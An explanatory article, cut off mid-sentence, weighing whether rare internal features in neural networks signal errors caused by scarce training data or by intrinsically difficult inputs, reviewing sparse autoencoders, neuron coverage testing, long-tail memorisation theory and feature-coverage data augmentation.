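# Rare internal features and model errors: scarce training data or difficult inputs?

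## Rare features, model errors and why the link between them is ambiguous

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Developers train it by showing it many examples (its training data) and adjusting its internal weights until its outputs are close to the right ones. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are called activations. A feature is a pattern in those activations that responds to some property of the input, such as fur in a photograph or legal phrasing in a text. Some features respond to half of all inputs, while others respond to one in a million.

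When a network gets an input wrong, the features that responded sometimes include ones that rarely respond to anything. There are two obvious explanations. On the coverage explanation, the training data held too few examples of whatever the rare feature represents, so the network never learned to handle it. On the difficulty explanation, the input was ambiguous, damaged, mislabelled or otherwise hard, and this caused both the odd activation and the error. The two explanations call for different repairs. Collecting more examples of the scarce kind should help if the coverage explanation holds, but will mostly waste money if the pictures are too blurred for anyone to read.

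### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The smallest unit one could examine is the neuron, a single number in a layer. Many networks pass each neuron's value through the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so its output is either positive or zero. A neuron is then "active" when its output is above zero, or above some small threshold that the researcher picks. Neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, and one property is often spread over many neurons. This apparently happens because networks represent more properties than they have neurons.

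A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations of one layer as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which asks whether such features track success and failure in models that control robots, uses a typical construction. Write h for the layer's activations. The encoder computes

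z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), then a = TopK(z, K),

and the decoder computes

ĥ = Da + b.

The matrix E produces one number per dictionary feature, and c shifts the point at which each feature switches on. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK sets all but the K largest numbers to zero. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their entries in a. The robot study used 2,048 features with K = 64, so at most about 3% of the dictionary could be active at any moment.

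Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping few features active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the common objective as the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(a). The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, Ω penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. In a TopK design, the fixed K limits the number of active features instead of Ω. This objective does not reward features for matching human concepts, so researchers have to check separately what a feature responds to.

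A feature is active on an input when its entry in a is above zero. But with K = 64, the 65th-strongest feature counts as inactive however strongly it responded, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that paraphrasing a text most often displaces the features nearest this cutoff. An inactive feature also doesn't prove that the property is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE may split one concept over several features, or a specialised feature may absorb a broader one. For example, an "animal" feature may stay at zero on a picture of a dog because the "dog" feature already carries that information. The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that, in models where a few activations are huge, on average 47 of an SAE's 50 most important features had no match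 in a separate run.

### Scoring the rarity of an input

A feature's firing frequency is the share of inputs in a specified dataset on which it is active. For language models, researchers usually count tokens (the words and word pieces the model reads) rather than whole texts. A rare feature is one with a low firing frequency.

Going from rare features to a rare input takes one more step, because an input activates many features at once. One simple score averages minus the logarithm of the frequency over the active features:

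R(x) = (1/n) × [−ln f₁ − ln f₂ − … − ln fₙ],

where f₁ to fₙ are the firing frequencies of the n features active on input x. Take an input with three active features that fire on 20%, 5% and 0.01% of a reference dataset. The three terms are 1.61, 3.00 and 9.21, and their mean is 4.61. Now replace the last feature with one that fires on 10% of the dataset. Its term falls to 2.30, and so does the mean. The score has a plain reading: it is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the frequencies, so the first input scores like one whose features all fire 1% of the time and the second like one whose features all fire 10% of the time.

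Because the score is an average, it dilutes a lone rare feature. If an SAE has 64 active features, 63 of them at 10% and one at 0.01%, the score rises only from 2.30 to 2.41. A researcher who suspects that single features cause the errors would do better with the maximum than with the mean. A feature with zero recorded firings makes the score infinite the first time it does fire, so the counts need a small constant added. A zero can also be an artifact of the SAE rather than a sign that something is rare in the world. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different models. Almost no features were permanently silent on GPT-2, an early language model, but more than 70% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The researchers traced the silence to a few activation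 dimensions with large average values, which hold some features below zero from the start of training.

Each rare feature seldom fires, but a typical text activates many of them. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* sorted the features of a GPT-2 SAE by how often they fired on a sample of a million activations, and classed 2,599 features as rare. Its validation texts each activated 131 of these on average. Practically any text therefore activates at least one rare feature, whether or not the model handles it correctly. Evidence of a link with errors would have to show that failed inputs activate more rare features, or rarer ones, than comparable inputs that the model got right.

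### Rare in which dataset?

Whether a feature is rare depends on the dataset in which it is counted. Suppose a company pretrains a language model on web text and then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, narrower set) on hospital notes. Researchers train an SAE on the model's activations over encyclopaedia articles and test the model on 2,000 exam questions. A feature for drug dosages might be uncommon in the web text, very common in the hospital notes, almost absent from the encyclopaedia articles and present in six of the exam questions.

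Only the pretraining and fine-tuning data shaped the model, so the coverage explanation concerns training coverage, meaning the number of examples in those data that contain the property the feature represents. If the property is rare in the SAE's own training data, the SAE may never form a clean feature for it, even if the model handles the property well. Lamsiyah and colleagues list the SAE's data coverage as a separate bottleneck and report that specialised sampling gives SAEs better access to rare concepts. Low frequency in the test set reflects what the test's makers chose to include.

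A feature that is rare in the data researchers examine may be common in the data the model was trained on. Pretraining sets run to trillions of tokens and companies seldom publish them, so researchers count how often a feature fires in whatever data they have. The robot study trained its SAE on activations from 500 rollouts, which are attempts by the robot model at its tasks. A feature that seldom fires in those rollouts might represent something that was common in the demonstrations the model learned from.

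Even when counted in the right dataset, a feature's firing frequency is only a proxy for training coverage. It depends on the finished model and on the SAE, including its feature splitting and absorption, whereas training coverage is a property of the training examples. Feature Activation Coverage, the measure in *Less is Enough* (2026), is a closer proxy because it is based on which task-relevant SAE features a training dataset activates at all.

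### What makes an input difficult

Intrinsic difficulty is the part of an input's error risk that more training examples of its kind would not remove. The term covers several quite different things.

An ambiguous input supports more than one answer. Some inputs are inherently ambiguous, such as the sentence "I saw her duck". Others once had a single answer but have lost the information needed to determine it. Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of clothing pictures for testing image classifiers, has separate classes for shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats, but shows every garment in 28 × 28 grey pixels. At that size, the buttons and collar that distinguish a shirt from a coat may be lost. Blur, cropping and sensor noise can also remove such details.

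An input can also be difficult because it is complex. A long arithmetic problem contains all the information needed to solve it and has exactly one right answer, yet models fail on it more often than on a short one. More examples of long problems may well reduce these errors, so complexity counts as intrinsic difficulty only to the extent that there is an error floor, an error rate that persists however many examples developers add.

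A wrong label in the test set causes a scoring error. If a picture shows a coat but is labelled "shirt", a network that answers "coat" is marked wrong. Changing the network will not fix the label. Wrong labels in the training data are different because the network learns wrong answers from them. A researcher who groups mislabelled test inputs with ambiguous ones will overstate how much the network gets wrong, and may look inside it for the cause of an error it never made. Measuring an input's difficulty without inferring it from the network's own mistakes is a separate problem.

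### The causal diagram

Scarce training data and difficult inputs would each be enough to make rare features and errors correlate. Under the coverage explanation, scarce training data leads to errors because the network has learned from few similar examples. It also makes the corresponding features fire rarely, almost by definition, at least where the reference data resemble the training data. Under the difficulty explanation, difficult inputs lead to errors and can also cause unusual activations. For example, a half-visible object may activate parts of several patterns that rarely occur together. Both explanations can be true at once.

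In the difficulty explanation, input difficulty is a confounder, a common cause that makes rare activation and error correlate although neither causes the other. If this explanation is right, removing the rare feature's influence would leave the error in place.

Difficulty can also reduce coverage. Night photographs are dark, so they carry less information, and people also take and collect fewer of them. Coverage is then a mediator, a step on the path by which one thing affects another, because part of the effect of darkness on error comes from having few examples. In an invented example, a network misreads 5% of day photographs and 20% of night ones. Retraining it on equal numbers of both lowers the night figure to 14% and leaves the day figure unchanged. Scarcity then accounts for 6 points of the original 15-point gap, and the darkness itself for the other 9. Both explanations would be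 partly right, but the correlation between "night" features and errors is not enough to calculate this split.

Studying only the failures distorts the picture in two ways. First, without the successes for comparison, nobody can tell whether rare features are more common in failures. Second, selecting only failures can make scarcity and difficulty look related when they are not. Suppose that out of 10,000 inputs, 1,000 are scarce in training and 1,000 are hard, and that the two properties are unrelated, so 100 inputs have both. If the network fails on every input that is scarce or hard and on no others, it fails 1,900 times. Among all inputs, 10% of the scarce ones are hard, the same as for the rest. Among the failures, 10% of the scarce inputs are still hard, but all of the others are hard, because nothing else could have made them fail. Someone who reads only the failures will wrongly conclude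 that scarcity and difficulty tend to exclude each other, and will feel entitled to attribute each error to one or the other.

### Rare co-activations and errors

The most direct early test of whether unusual internal activity signals error used pairs of neurons instead of SAE features. In *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) trained four small networks on Fashion-MNIST, leaving one of the ten clothing classes out of each network's training. For every pair of neurons, they computed how often the second was active when the first was, over the training images. They treated a pair as rare if this rate was below 5% (they also tried 1% and 0.1%). They then counted the rare pairs that each of 10,000 test images activated, and compared the counts for images the network classified correctly, images it got wrong, and images from the missing class.

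| Network | Correct | Wrong | Missing class | Correct and wrong differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no ankle boots in training | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 | Yes |
| Same, without an output for ankle boots | 26,221 | 28,799 | 77,398 | Yes |
| Convolutional, no shirts in training | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 | No |
| Small fully connected, no ankle boots in training | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% | No |

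The first three rows give the mean number of rare pairs per image. The last row gives the share of images with any rare pair, because the small network never produced more than one per image. In all four rows, the cutoff is 5% and any output above zero counts as active.

A class missing from the training data is the purest case of the coverage explanation, because the network has no chance to learn the right answer. Leaving out ankle boots roughly tripled the number of rare pairs, so a complete lack of training data can show up as internal rarity. It does not always do so. A network with an output for shirts but no shirts in its training data had only 12% more rare pairs on shirts than on correctly classified images, plausibly because a shirt activates much the same patterns as a T-shirt, pullover or coat.

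Among the classes that the networks were trained on, rare pairs were only weakly linked to errors. In the first network, wrong answers had on average 4% more rare pairs than right ones, though the medians differed more (13,811 against 9,380). In the network trained without shirts, the mean was lower for wrong answers, but not significantly. The highest count in the first network, 739,477 rare pairs, came from an image it classified correctly. Myllyaho and colleagues concluded that rare pairs might reveal drift in the incoming data but were unpromising for catching individual mistakes.

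Myllyaho and colleagues did not measure difficulty, but their error counts hint that the mistakes came more from ambiguity than from scarcity. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of training images in every class, so no trained class was scarcer than another. Yet the network trained without ankle boots made 735 errors on the nine classes it was trained on, while the same design trained without shirts, the garment with the most look-alikes, made only 391. Scarce styles within a class could still have played a part. The number of rare pairs may also reflect how many neurons an image activates. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of active neurons, so an image that activates more neurons has more chances to set off rare pairs, whether or not anything about it is unusual.

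### Neuron coverage in software testing

A larger and older literature addresses a related question. Software engineers judge how thoroughly they have tested a program by measuring what share of its code the tests run. In 2017, researchers adapted this measure to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in a test set activates above a threshold. They hoped that test sets with higher coverage would expose more faults, and that retraining on these tests would make networks more robust, meaning less easily misled by small changes to an input.

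Neuron coverage describes a whole test set, and it counts a neuron that fires once the same as one that fires constantly. Despite the name, it does not measure training coverage, nor does it measure the rarity of a single input. An input that activates many common neurons can raise coverage a lot while scoring low on rarity. If an input activates one very rare neuron among a handful of others, it adds at most that neuron, and nothing if another test has already activated it. The results that follow are therefore only indirect evidence about rare features.

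Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively (between −0.16 and −0.29) with an estimate of how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. Retraining on tests that raised coverage did not reliably make the networks more robust.

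Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, grouped similar misclassifications into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They then drew random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images and tested whether sets with higher coverage contained more faults. They used six combinations of model and dataset, seven coverage measures and five set sizes, for a total of 210 configurations. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in 18 of them, while about five would be expected by chance. A measure of how varied the images were, computed without looking inside the tested network, correlated with faults in all 30 of its configurations.

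In that study, Aghababaeyan and colleagues also ran the kind of check that the causal diagram requires. More varied test sets might contain more clusters of every kind, including clusters of errors, even if variety had nothing to do with faults. They therefore clustered all the test images, whether the model got them right or wrong, and looked for a positive correlation between the number of clusters in a set and the number of faults. They found none in eight comparisons, which removes one possible confounder. They did not check the difficulty of the images.

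In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) altered street and crowd photographs until a person detector failed, then added the failures to its training data and retrained it. In some runs, they used an altered photograph only if it also raised neuron coverage, a sign of unusual neuron activity. Retraining improved the detector's score by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the kind of alteration, but the coverage requirement brought no benefit.

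These studies tested small image models several years ago, and newer models or measures might behave better. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and still counted the link between coverage and the aims of testing among the open problems. At least one recent attempt to predict failures from internal activations does not use rarity. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) instead trains a detector on how activations change from early layers to late ones.

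In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative later test, trying seven coverage measures on five language models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. Coverage tracked the variety of a test set in 26 of 33 configurations by one standard and 30 of 33 by another. To study errors, they compared inputs that made the models fail with inputs that merely contained noise, and the failures added only 0.32% more coverage than the noise did. Without the noisy inputs, the extra coverage from the failures would have looked like a sign of error. Ren and colleagues attribute most of it to the inputs being new.

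## The case that scarce training data causes the errors

### Few examples, few updates

Developers train a network on batches of perhaps a few hundred examples. After each batch, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, and shifts every weight slightly to lower that error. The coverage explanation starts from the fact that, in this procedure, an example on which a feature is inactive provides no information about how to use that feature.

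Take a network that separates scam messages from ordinary mail. Its last layer multiplies each feature's activation aᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability p that the message is a scam. If y is the right answer (1 for a scam, 0 otherwise), the gradient of the standard error measure with respect to wᵢ is

(p − y) × aᵢ.

When a feature is inactive, aᵢ is zero, so the gradient for wᵢ is also zero and wᵢ doesn't change. If a feature fires on one message in 100,000, its weight gets at most ten updates per pass through a training set of a million messages.

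Suppose the feature fires only on scams, always with an activation of 1, and is the only evidence available. Its weight starts at zero, and each update changes the weight by a tenth of the gradient. The network gives such a message a 61% chance of being a scam after 10 updates and a 99% chance after 1,000.

Extra updates can't make up for a shortage of distinct examples. A developer could reach 1,000 updates by showing the network the same ten messages a hundred times. Many training algorithms have a similar effect because they take larger steps for weights whose gradients are usually small. Neither method adds evidence. If eight of the ten messages happen to mention a parcel, the network may learn to rely on the parcel, and further passes will only reinforce that mistake. The number of examples a feature needs also depends on what else the network has learned. After training on thousands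 of scams about bank accounts, it probably needs few examples about pension accounts, because the two activate many of the same features.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

A single rare feature can account for only a few errors, so scarcity can explain a large share of a network's failures only if there are many rare cases. Feldman's theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) assumes that there are. According to the theory, the main obstacle to accuracy is too little data on rare and atypical cases, rather than noise in the labels. Collections of photographs and texts typically have a long tail, in which a few kinds of example are common and a great many appear only once or twice each.

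Suppose a training set holds 10,000 photographs of birds, and 2,000 of them are the only one of their kind, such as a heron seen from directly below or a wet owl. If each of these kinds typically makes up about one in 10,000 of all bird photographs, together they make up about 20% of the photographs the network will process in use. A network that treats every one-off as noise could get up to a fifth of its future inputs wrong. That figure depends on how often these kinds recur, and if most of them never do, ignoring them would cause almost no errors.

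Feldman concluded that a learning algorithm may have to memorise one-off examples to get close to the lowest achievable error. The definition of memorisation compares two training runs. For a training example x with label y,

memorisation = P(network answers y on x after training with x) − P(network answers y on x after training without x).

If 95% of networks trained with the wet owl recognise it, and only 15% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.80. A high score means that the network did not learn this case from the other 9,999 photographs. The score measures scarcity without using internal features.

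*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, credits Feldman and Zhang with confirming the theory on image classifiers, and Zheng and Jiang with supporting it in language processing. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was, by its own account, the first work to test the theory on language tasks, where others had assumed it held. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps a network handle inputs that combine several rare features. The survey cautions that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, and that where many labels are wrong, memorising them can make a network worse.

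Wrong labels cause a deeper problem for using memorisation as evidence of scarcity. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare kind are statistically indistinguishable during training. A coat labelled "shirt" gets a high memorisation score because no other example supports its label, and so does a correctly labelled but very odd shirt.

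The theory also concerns rare kinds of input, but rare inputs do not always activate rare features, as the Fashion-MNIST network trained without shirts showed.

### Dominant features and rare features

In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) connected the long tail of inputs to a long tail of internal features. They trained 20 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and cars. Each copy was trained on a different random set of 45,000 images. To find features, they used principal components, the directions along which a network's activations vary most, rather than an SAE. They took 50 components from the last hidden layer of each network and grouped those that responded alike in different networks, which left 680 features. They counted an image as containing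 a feature if the feature's scaled activation was above the 90th percentile of all scaled activations.

A few of these features appeared in thousands of test images, but most of the others appeared in far fewer. The researchers then compared images by confidence, which they define as the share of the 20 networks that gave the right answer. Low-confidence images contained more features in total and more features that were rare in the test images. The photographs with the fewest features showed their subjects in standard poses, while those with the most showed unusual specimens or odd viewpoints. This link between rare features and errors on individual inputs is the kind of evidence the coverage explanation needs. Myllyaho and colleagues had found only a weak link for pairs of neurons.

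Jiang and colleagues also found that the more images a feature appeared in, the more of the 20 networks had learned it. They took this as a sign that networks learn features roughly in proportion to their frequency. But part of the correlation probably comes from how they counted. An image counted as containing a feature if any network's version of it passed the threshold, so a feature that all 20 networks shared had 20 chances to be counted in each image.

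From these observations the researchers built a simple mathematical model with two classes. Typical inputs carry a few dominant features, which are common, and atypical inputs carry many rare ones. A network learns a limited number of features, and it learns more of the dominant ones because they occur more often. If it has learned at least one of the features in an input, it answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. For an input with n features out of t available, and a network that has learned c of those t, the probability of having no feature in common is

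C(t − c, n) / C(t, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The error rate is half of this.

In the default settings, each class has 20 dominant features and 180 rare ones. A typical input carries 5 of the dominant features, and an atypical input carries 10 of the rare ones. The network learns 7 dominant and 3 rare features for each class. The formula then gives an error rate of 4% on typical inputs and 42% on atypical ones. Atypical inputs carry twice as many features, but this hardly helps because the network has learned only 3 of the 180 rare ones. The model also reproduces the pattern in confidence. Each network learns its own random selection of features, and about 92% of networks have learned at least one feature of a given typical input. Only about 16% have learned one of a given atypical input, and the rest have to guess.

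So far the limit has been the network's capacity. To represent a limit in the data, Jiang and colleagues define coverage, β, as the share of all features that are present in the training data. Even the best network can then learn only βt of the t features, so its error rate is at least

½ × C((1 − β)t, n) / C(t, n).

For atypical inputs in the default settings, this minimum falls from 30% to 5% when the share of rare features covered by the training data rises from 5% to 20%. A modest increase in coverage can remove most of the errors because an atypical input has ten features and the network needs to recognise only one.

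The researchers compared this curve with real networks by training ResNet18 on between 5% and 100% of CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, as in the model, but the early rise was steeper. They suggest that coverage grows quickly at first and slowly later, possibly because networks learn features differently from small training sets than from large ones. But a larger training set contains more examples of common features as well as rare ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rare features.

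The model did better on a prediction that its makers tested afterwards. Two networks trained separately tend to agree about as often as each is right. According to the model, this match depends on the balance between rare and dominant features. Merging CIFAR-10's classes into broader ones should therefore preserve it, while sorting the photographs by how blue they are should disturb it. The gap between agreement and accuracy was 4 or 5 percentage points however the researchers merged the classes, and between 5 and 10 points across the colour groups. This supports the idea that feature frequencies shape a network's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence on whether more training examples would correct them.

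The model has no ambiguous inputs or wrong labels, and one familiar feature guarantees the right answer, so errors fall towards zero as coverage and capacity grow. Jiang and colleagues trace the "irreducible" error they discuss to training sets that are too small and to features that standard training cannot learn. Neither cause covers a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog. The model therefore shows that scarcity alone could produce the pattern in the 20 networks, but not how much of the pattern it did produce, since a car photographed from an odd angle may be hard to recognise however many such photographs the network has seen. The researchers also leave open how gradient descent, the updating procedure described above, would lead networks to learn features in proportion to their frequency.

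### Neuron states that training seldom produced

Jiang and colleagues measured rarity in test images, whereas the coverage explanation locates the shortage in the training data. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, measured it there. Their score applies to a neuron's state, which combines the neuron's output with its influence on the network's prediction and with how strongly that prediction favours some classes over others. They scale the state to lie between 0 and 1 and record how densely the training inputs fill each part of that range. If κ(s) is the density at state s, the coverage of that state is

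Φ(s) = min(κ(s), r) / r,

where r is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. With r set to 2, a state with a density of 0.5 scores 0.25, and any state with a density of 2 or more scores 1. To score a whole input, the researchers average over the neurons in a layer and add up the layers.

The reasoning comes from software testing. If training inputs rarely put a neuron into a certain state, training has little chance to correct the network's behaviour in that state, so a fault there is more likely to survive. A measure of this rarity can score a single input, whereas neuron coverage, an older measure, describes a set of tests.

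Liu and colleagues first used it to recognise unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, an image from the CIFAR-10 test set scored higher than one from another dataset about 95% of the time, averaged over four datasets. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the average was 87%, but the result for photographs of places was only 73%, worse than most rival methods.

They then scored whole networks by how much of each neuron's range the training data covered. They used the DomainBed benchmark, which tests classifiers on kinds of images they weren't trained on, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. Networks with higher coverage tended to be more accurate on the unfamiliar images. For one network design, coverage predicted how models ranked on this accuracy better than their accuracy on familiar images did, with a rank correlation about 11.6 percentage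 points higher.

Both results fit the coverage explanation, but neither concerns ordinary mistakes on individual inputs. The DomainBed correlation compares whole networks. In the detection experiments, the unfamiliar images often belong to none of the classes the network was trained on, so it cannot give a right answer. The score also partly reflects difficulty, because a neuron's state depends partly on how confident the network's prediction is. An ambiguous image that gets similar probabilities for two classes can have an unusual score even if the training set contained many similar images.

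### Adding examples for missing features

If missing examples cause errors, supplying them should reduce the errors. *Less is Enough* describes an attempt to do this for language models. Li and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained an SAE with 65,536 features on activations from its middle layer. A text activates a feature if the feature's value exceeds a threshold on at least one token.

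Their main task was detecting toxic requests. For each SAE feature, they gave another language model, GPT-4o-mini, the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly and asked whether the feature was relevant to toxicity. One relevant feature responded to questions about whom to rob, and another to questions about cheating in exams. A feature that responded to the word "According" was irrelevant. Two people checked a sample of the features that GPT-4o-mini had selected for this task, and both agreed with its judgement on 84% of them.

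The researchers then compared a training dataset with a broader "anchor" dataset that stands in for the whole task. Feature Activation Coverage is

FAC = (relevant features that the training data activate) / (relevant features that the anchor data activate).

A feature counts as present in a dataset if at least one text activates it. It is missing from the fine-tuning data if it appears in the anchor data but not there. For toxicity, 214 features were missing by this measure, based on an anchor set of 8,637 texts. The SAE could find them because Llama had already formed them in earlier training. The model still had to learn from the fine-tuning examples how to use them, just as the scam filter had to learn the weight wᵢ.

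The researchers generated new texts to cover the missing features. They gave a language model a description of a missing feature, had it write a few candidates, and used the SAE to pick one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly. They then showed the model this pair as a guide, had it write more texts, and discarded any that did not activate the feature enough. The resulting texts activated 82% of the missing toxicity features, compared with 70% for texts written from descriptions alone.

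Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 200 of these texts and tested it on 2,853 real user requests, of which 7% were toxic. The score in the table is the area under the precision–recall curve. It would be 100 if the model rated every toxic request above every harmless one, and about 7 if it rated them at random.

| Added training examples | Toxicity-detection score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0 |
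| Aimed at underrepresented clusters of raw activations | 45.6 |
| Aimed at random SAE features | 50.6 |
| From SynAlign, the best rival method | 58.8 |
| Aimed at missing relevant features | 62.6 |

Across datasets made by different methods, FAC and this score correlated at 0.95. The correlations for other tasks were lower but still high: 0.85 for judging which of two answers is better, 0.79 and 0.88 for two tests of steering a model's behaviour, and 0.72 for following instructions. The steering results deserve less weight because those tests had only five and seven missing features, so coverage could take just a few values. Datasets with a larger proportion of distinct words or word pairs tended to do worse, so simple variety in wording does not explain the toxicity result.

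In a further experiment, the researchers varied coverage by supplying examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the missing features. In one version they wrote one example per feature, so the dataset grew with coverage. In the other they kept the total at 200 examples, so lower coverage meant more examples of each covered feature. Scores rose with coverage in both versions. At a given level of coverage, increasing the total to 200 helped only slightly.

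When the researchers trained only the final classifying layer, the toxicity score was 45.6 with 30% of the features and 49.1 with all of them. This setting closely matches the mechanism described at the start of this section, because the features stay fixed and only the weights applied to them change. But the score without any added examples was 39.0, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the first 30% of features.

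Whether a feature had any data seemed to matter more than how much it had. Li and colleagues tried versions of FAC that took into account how often or how strongly the examples activated each feature, and the scores stayed within about a point of the original. Writing more examples per missing feature, up to five, did improve the score, but by less each time. In another test, they found 113 features still missing after one round of training, and a second round of examples raised the score from 61.1 to 64.2.

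The method improved reasoning much less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models improved by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, which tests programming, Llama did not improve and the other two gained 0.8 and 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on processes spread over many layers, which an SAE on one layer cannot capture. Difficulty could explain the results just as well, since these models may fail on long problems for reasons that a few more examples will not change.

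### Coverage, relevance or difficulty?

The correlation of 0.95 is between whole datasets and overall test scores. Datasets with high coverage could produce better models even if rare features played no part in the models' mistakes, for example because the method that covers the most features also produces the clearest examples. To link coverage to errors, one would need to know which requests the model newly got right. The coverage explanation would gain a lot of support if these were mostly requests that activate the previously missing features, but little if the improvement were spread evenly over all requests.

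The comparison with random features is the closest thing to a control in *Less is Enough*. Examples aimed at random SAE features produced about half of the improvement, so about half came from something other than choosing the right gaps. The other half is hard to interpret because the 214 targeted features were both relevant to toxicity and missing from the training data, while random features would mostly be neither. A better control would use relevant features that the training data already covered. If examples of those helped as much as the targeted examples, the benefit would come from relevance rather than from filling gaps. The training set contained only about 200 toxic examples, so any clear example of a toxic request may have helped.

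One of the experiments with other models is also hard to reconcile with the idea of filling gaps. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, it scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher with examples based on Llama's features than with examples based on its own. A model's own features should best show what it lacks. Llama's SAE may have produced cleaner features, but then some of the gains attributed to coverage would have come from better examples.

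The researchers kept the total at 200 examples, so having more data can't explain the result, but difficulty still might. Requests that activate missing features may be harder to judge because they use slang, hint at a crime without naming it, or ask for it in the form of a story. The researchers did not compare requests of equal difficulty, which studies of sentence pairs with controlled frequencies try to do.

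Supporters of the coverage explanation can reasonably reply that only the training data changed. The test requests kept the same ambiguities and wrong labels. By definition, more examples cannot remove errors that come from intrinsic difficulty, so the errors that disappeared must have had another cause. The obvious candidate is a shortage of useful training examples, whether the new ones helped by filling gaps or by being relevant.

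The reply covers only the errors that went away. Even the best model in the table scored 62.6 out of 100, and the remaining errors could come from features that are still poorly covered, from ambiguous requests or from disputed labels. The reply is also limited to fine-tuning, where 200 texts can be a large share of the relevant data. Experiments that remove documents from the pretraining data or insert new ones could test whether scarcity in pretraining has the same effect.

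## The case that difficult inputs cause both

The difficulty explanation requires that ambiguous or damaged inputs cause errors, which few people would dispute, and that they also activate rare features. The second claim is less obvious, because a photograph too dark to read might just activate the usual features more weakly.

### Ambiguous inputs

An input that supports two answers may activate the features for both. Each feature can be common while the combination is rare. Suppose that a "cat" feature and a "dog" feature each fire on 5% of the photographs in a reference dataset, but fire together on only 0.01%. A photograph that could show either animal activates both. R(x), which averages over single features, is only 3.00 for this pair, whereas the negative logarithm of the pair's own frequency is 9.21. A researcher who counts features one at a time would therefore miss that the combination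 is rare.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, documented this kind of double activation in text. They used sentence openings that allow two readings, such as "After the politician signed the bill", where the bill may be the thing signed or, if the next word is "was", the subject of a new clause. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, they found SAE features that favour one reading or the other, including subject detectors and object detectors. On the ambiguous openings, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. Switching the subject detectors on and the object detectors off reversed the model's usual preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

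No amount of training would let the model predict with certainty which word comes next, since both continuations are possible English. But Hanna and Mueller did not measure how often the two groups of features are active together in ordinary text. Many English nouns can briefly be read as either a subject or an object, so this may happen quite often. The experiment also produced no errors to explain, because a language model can divide its probability between both continuations.

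In *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) studied errors more directly by asking Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, factual questions 20 times each. When the answers varied a lot, some SAE features had stronger negative correlations with each other, but only in two of the 13 layers tested. Harshavardhan also scored how far the active features pointed in opposing directions. This score distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.689. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random right answer and a random wrong answer in the correct order, so 0.5 is chance. The model's own confidence did better, at 0.808. Questions counted as ambiguous if their answers varied, regardless of wording, so a clear question about an obscure writer could count as ambiguous even though scarce training data is the more likely cause of the varied answers.

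### Damaged inputs

Damaging an input is a more direct test, because a researcher can do it while leaving everything else unchanged. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Gaps in what the model had learned about a subject can't explain the drop, because each question's subject and right answer stayed the same. The number of active SAE features rose as the researchers added more typos. In a toy version of GPT-2 trained on simple stories, a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. Typos thus affected both the features and the errors, as a confounder would.

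The extra features were often rare ones, according to Suresh and colleagues, who built rarity into a score for unusual inputs. Part of the score adds up, over all active features,

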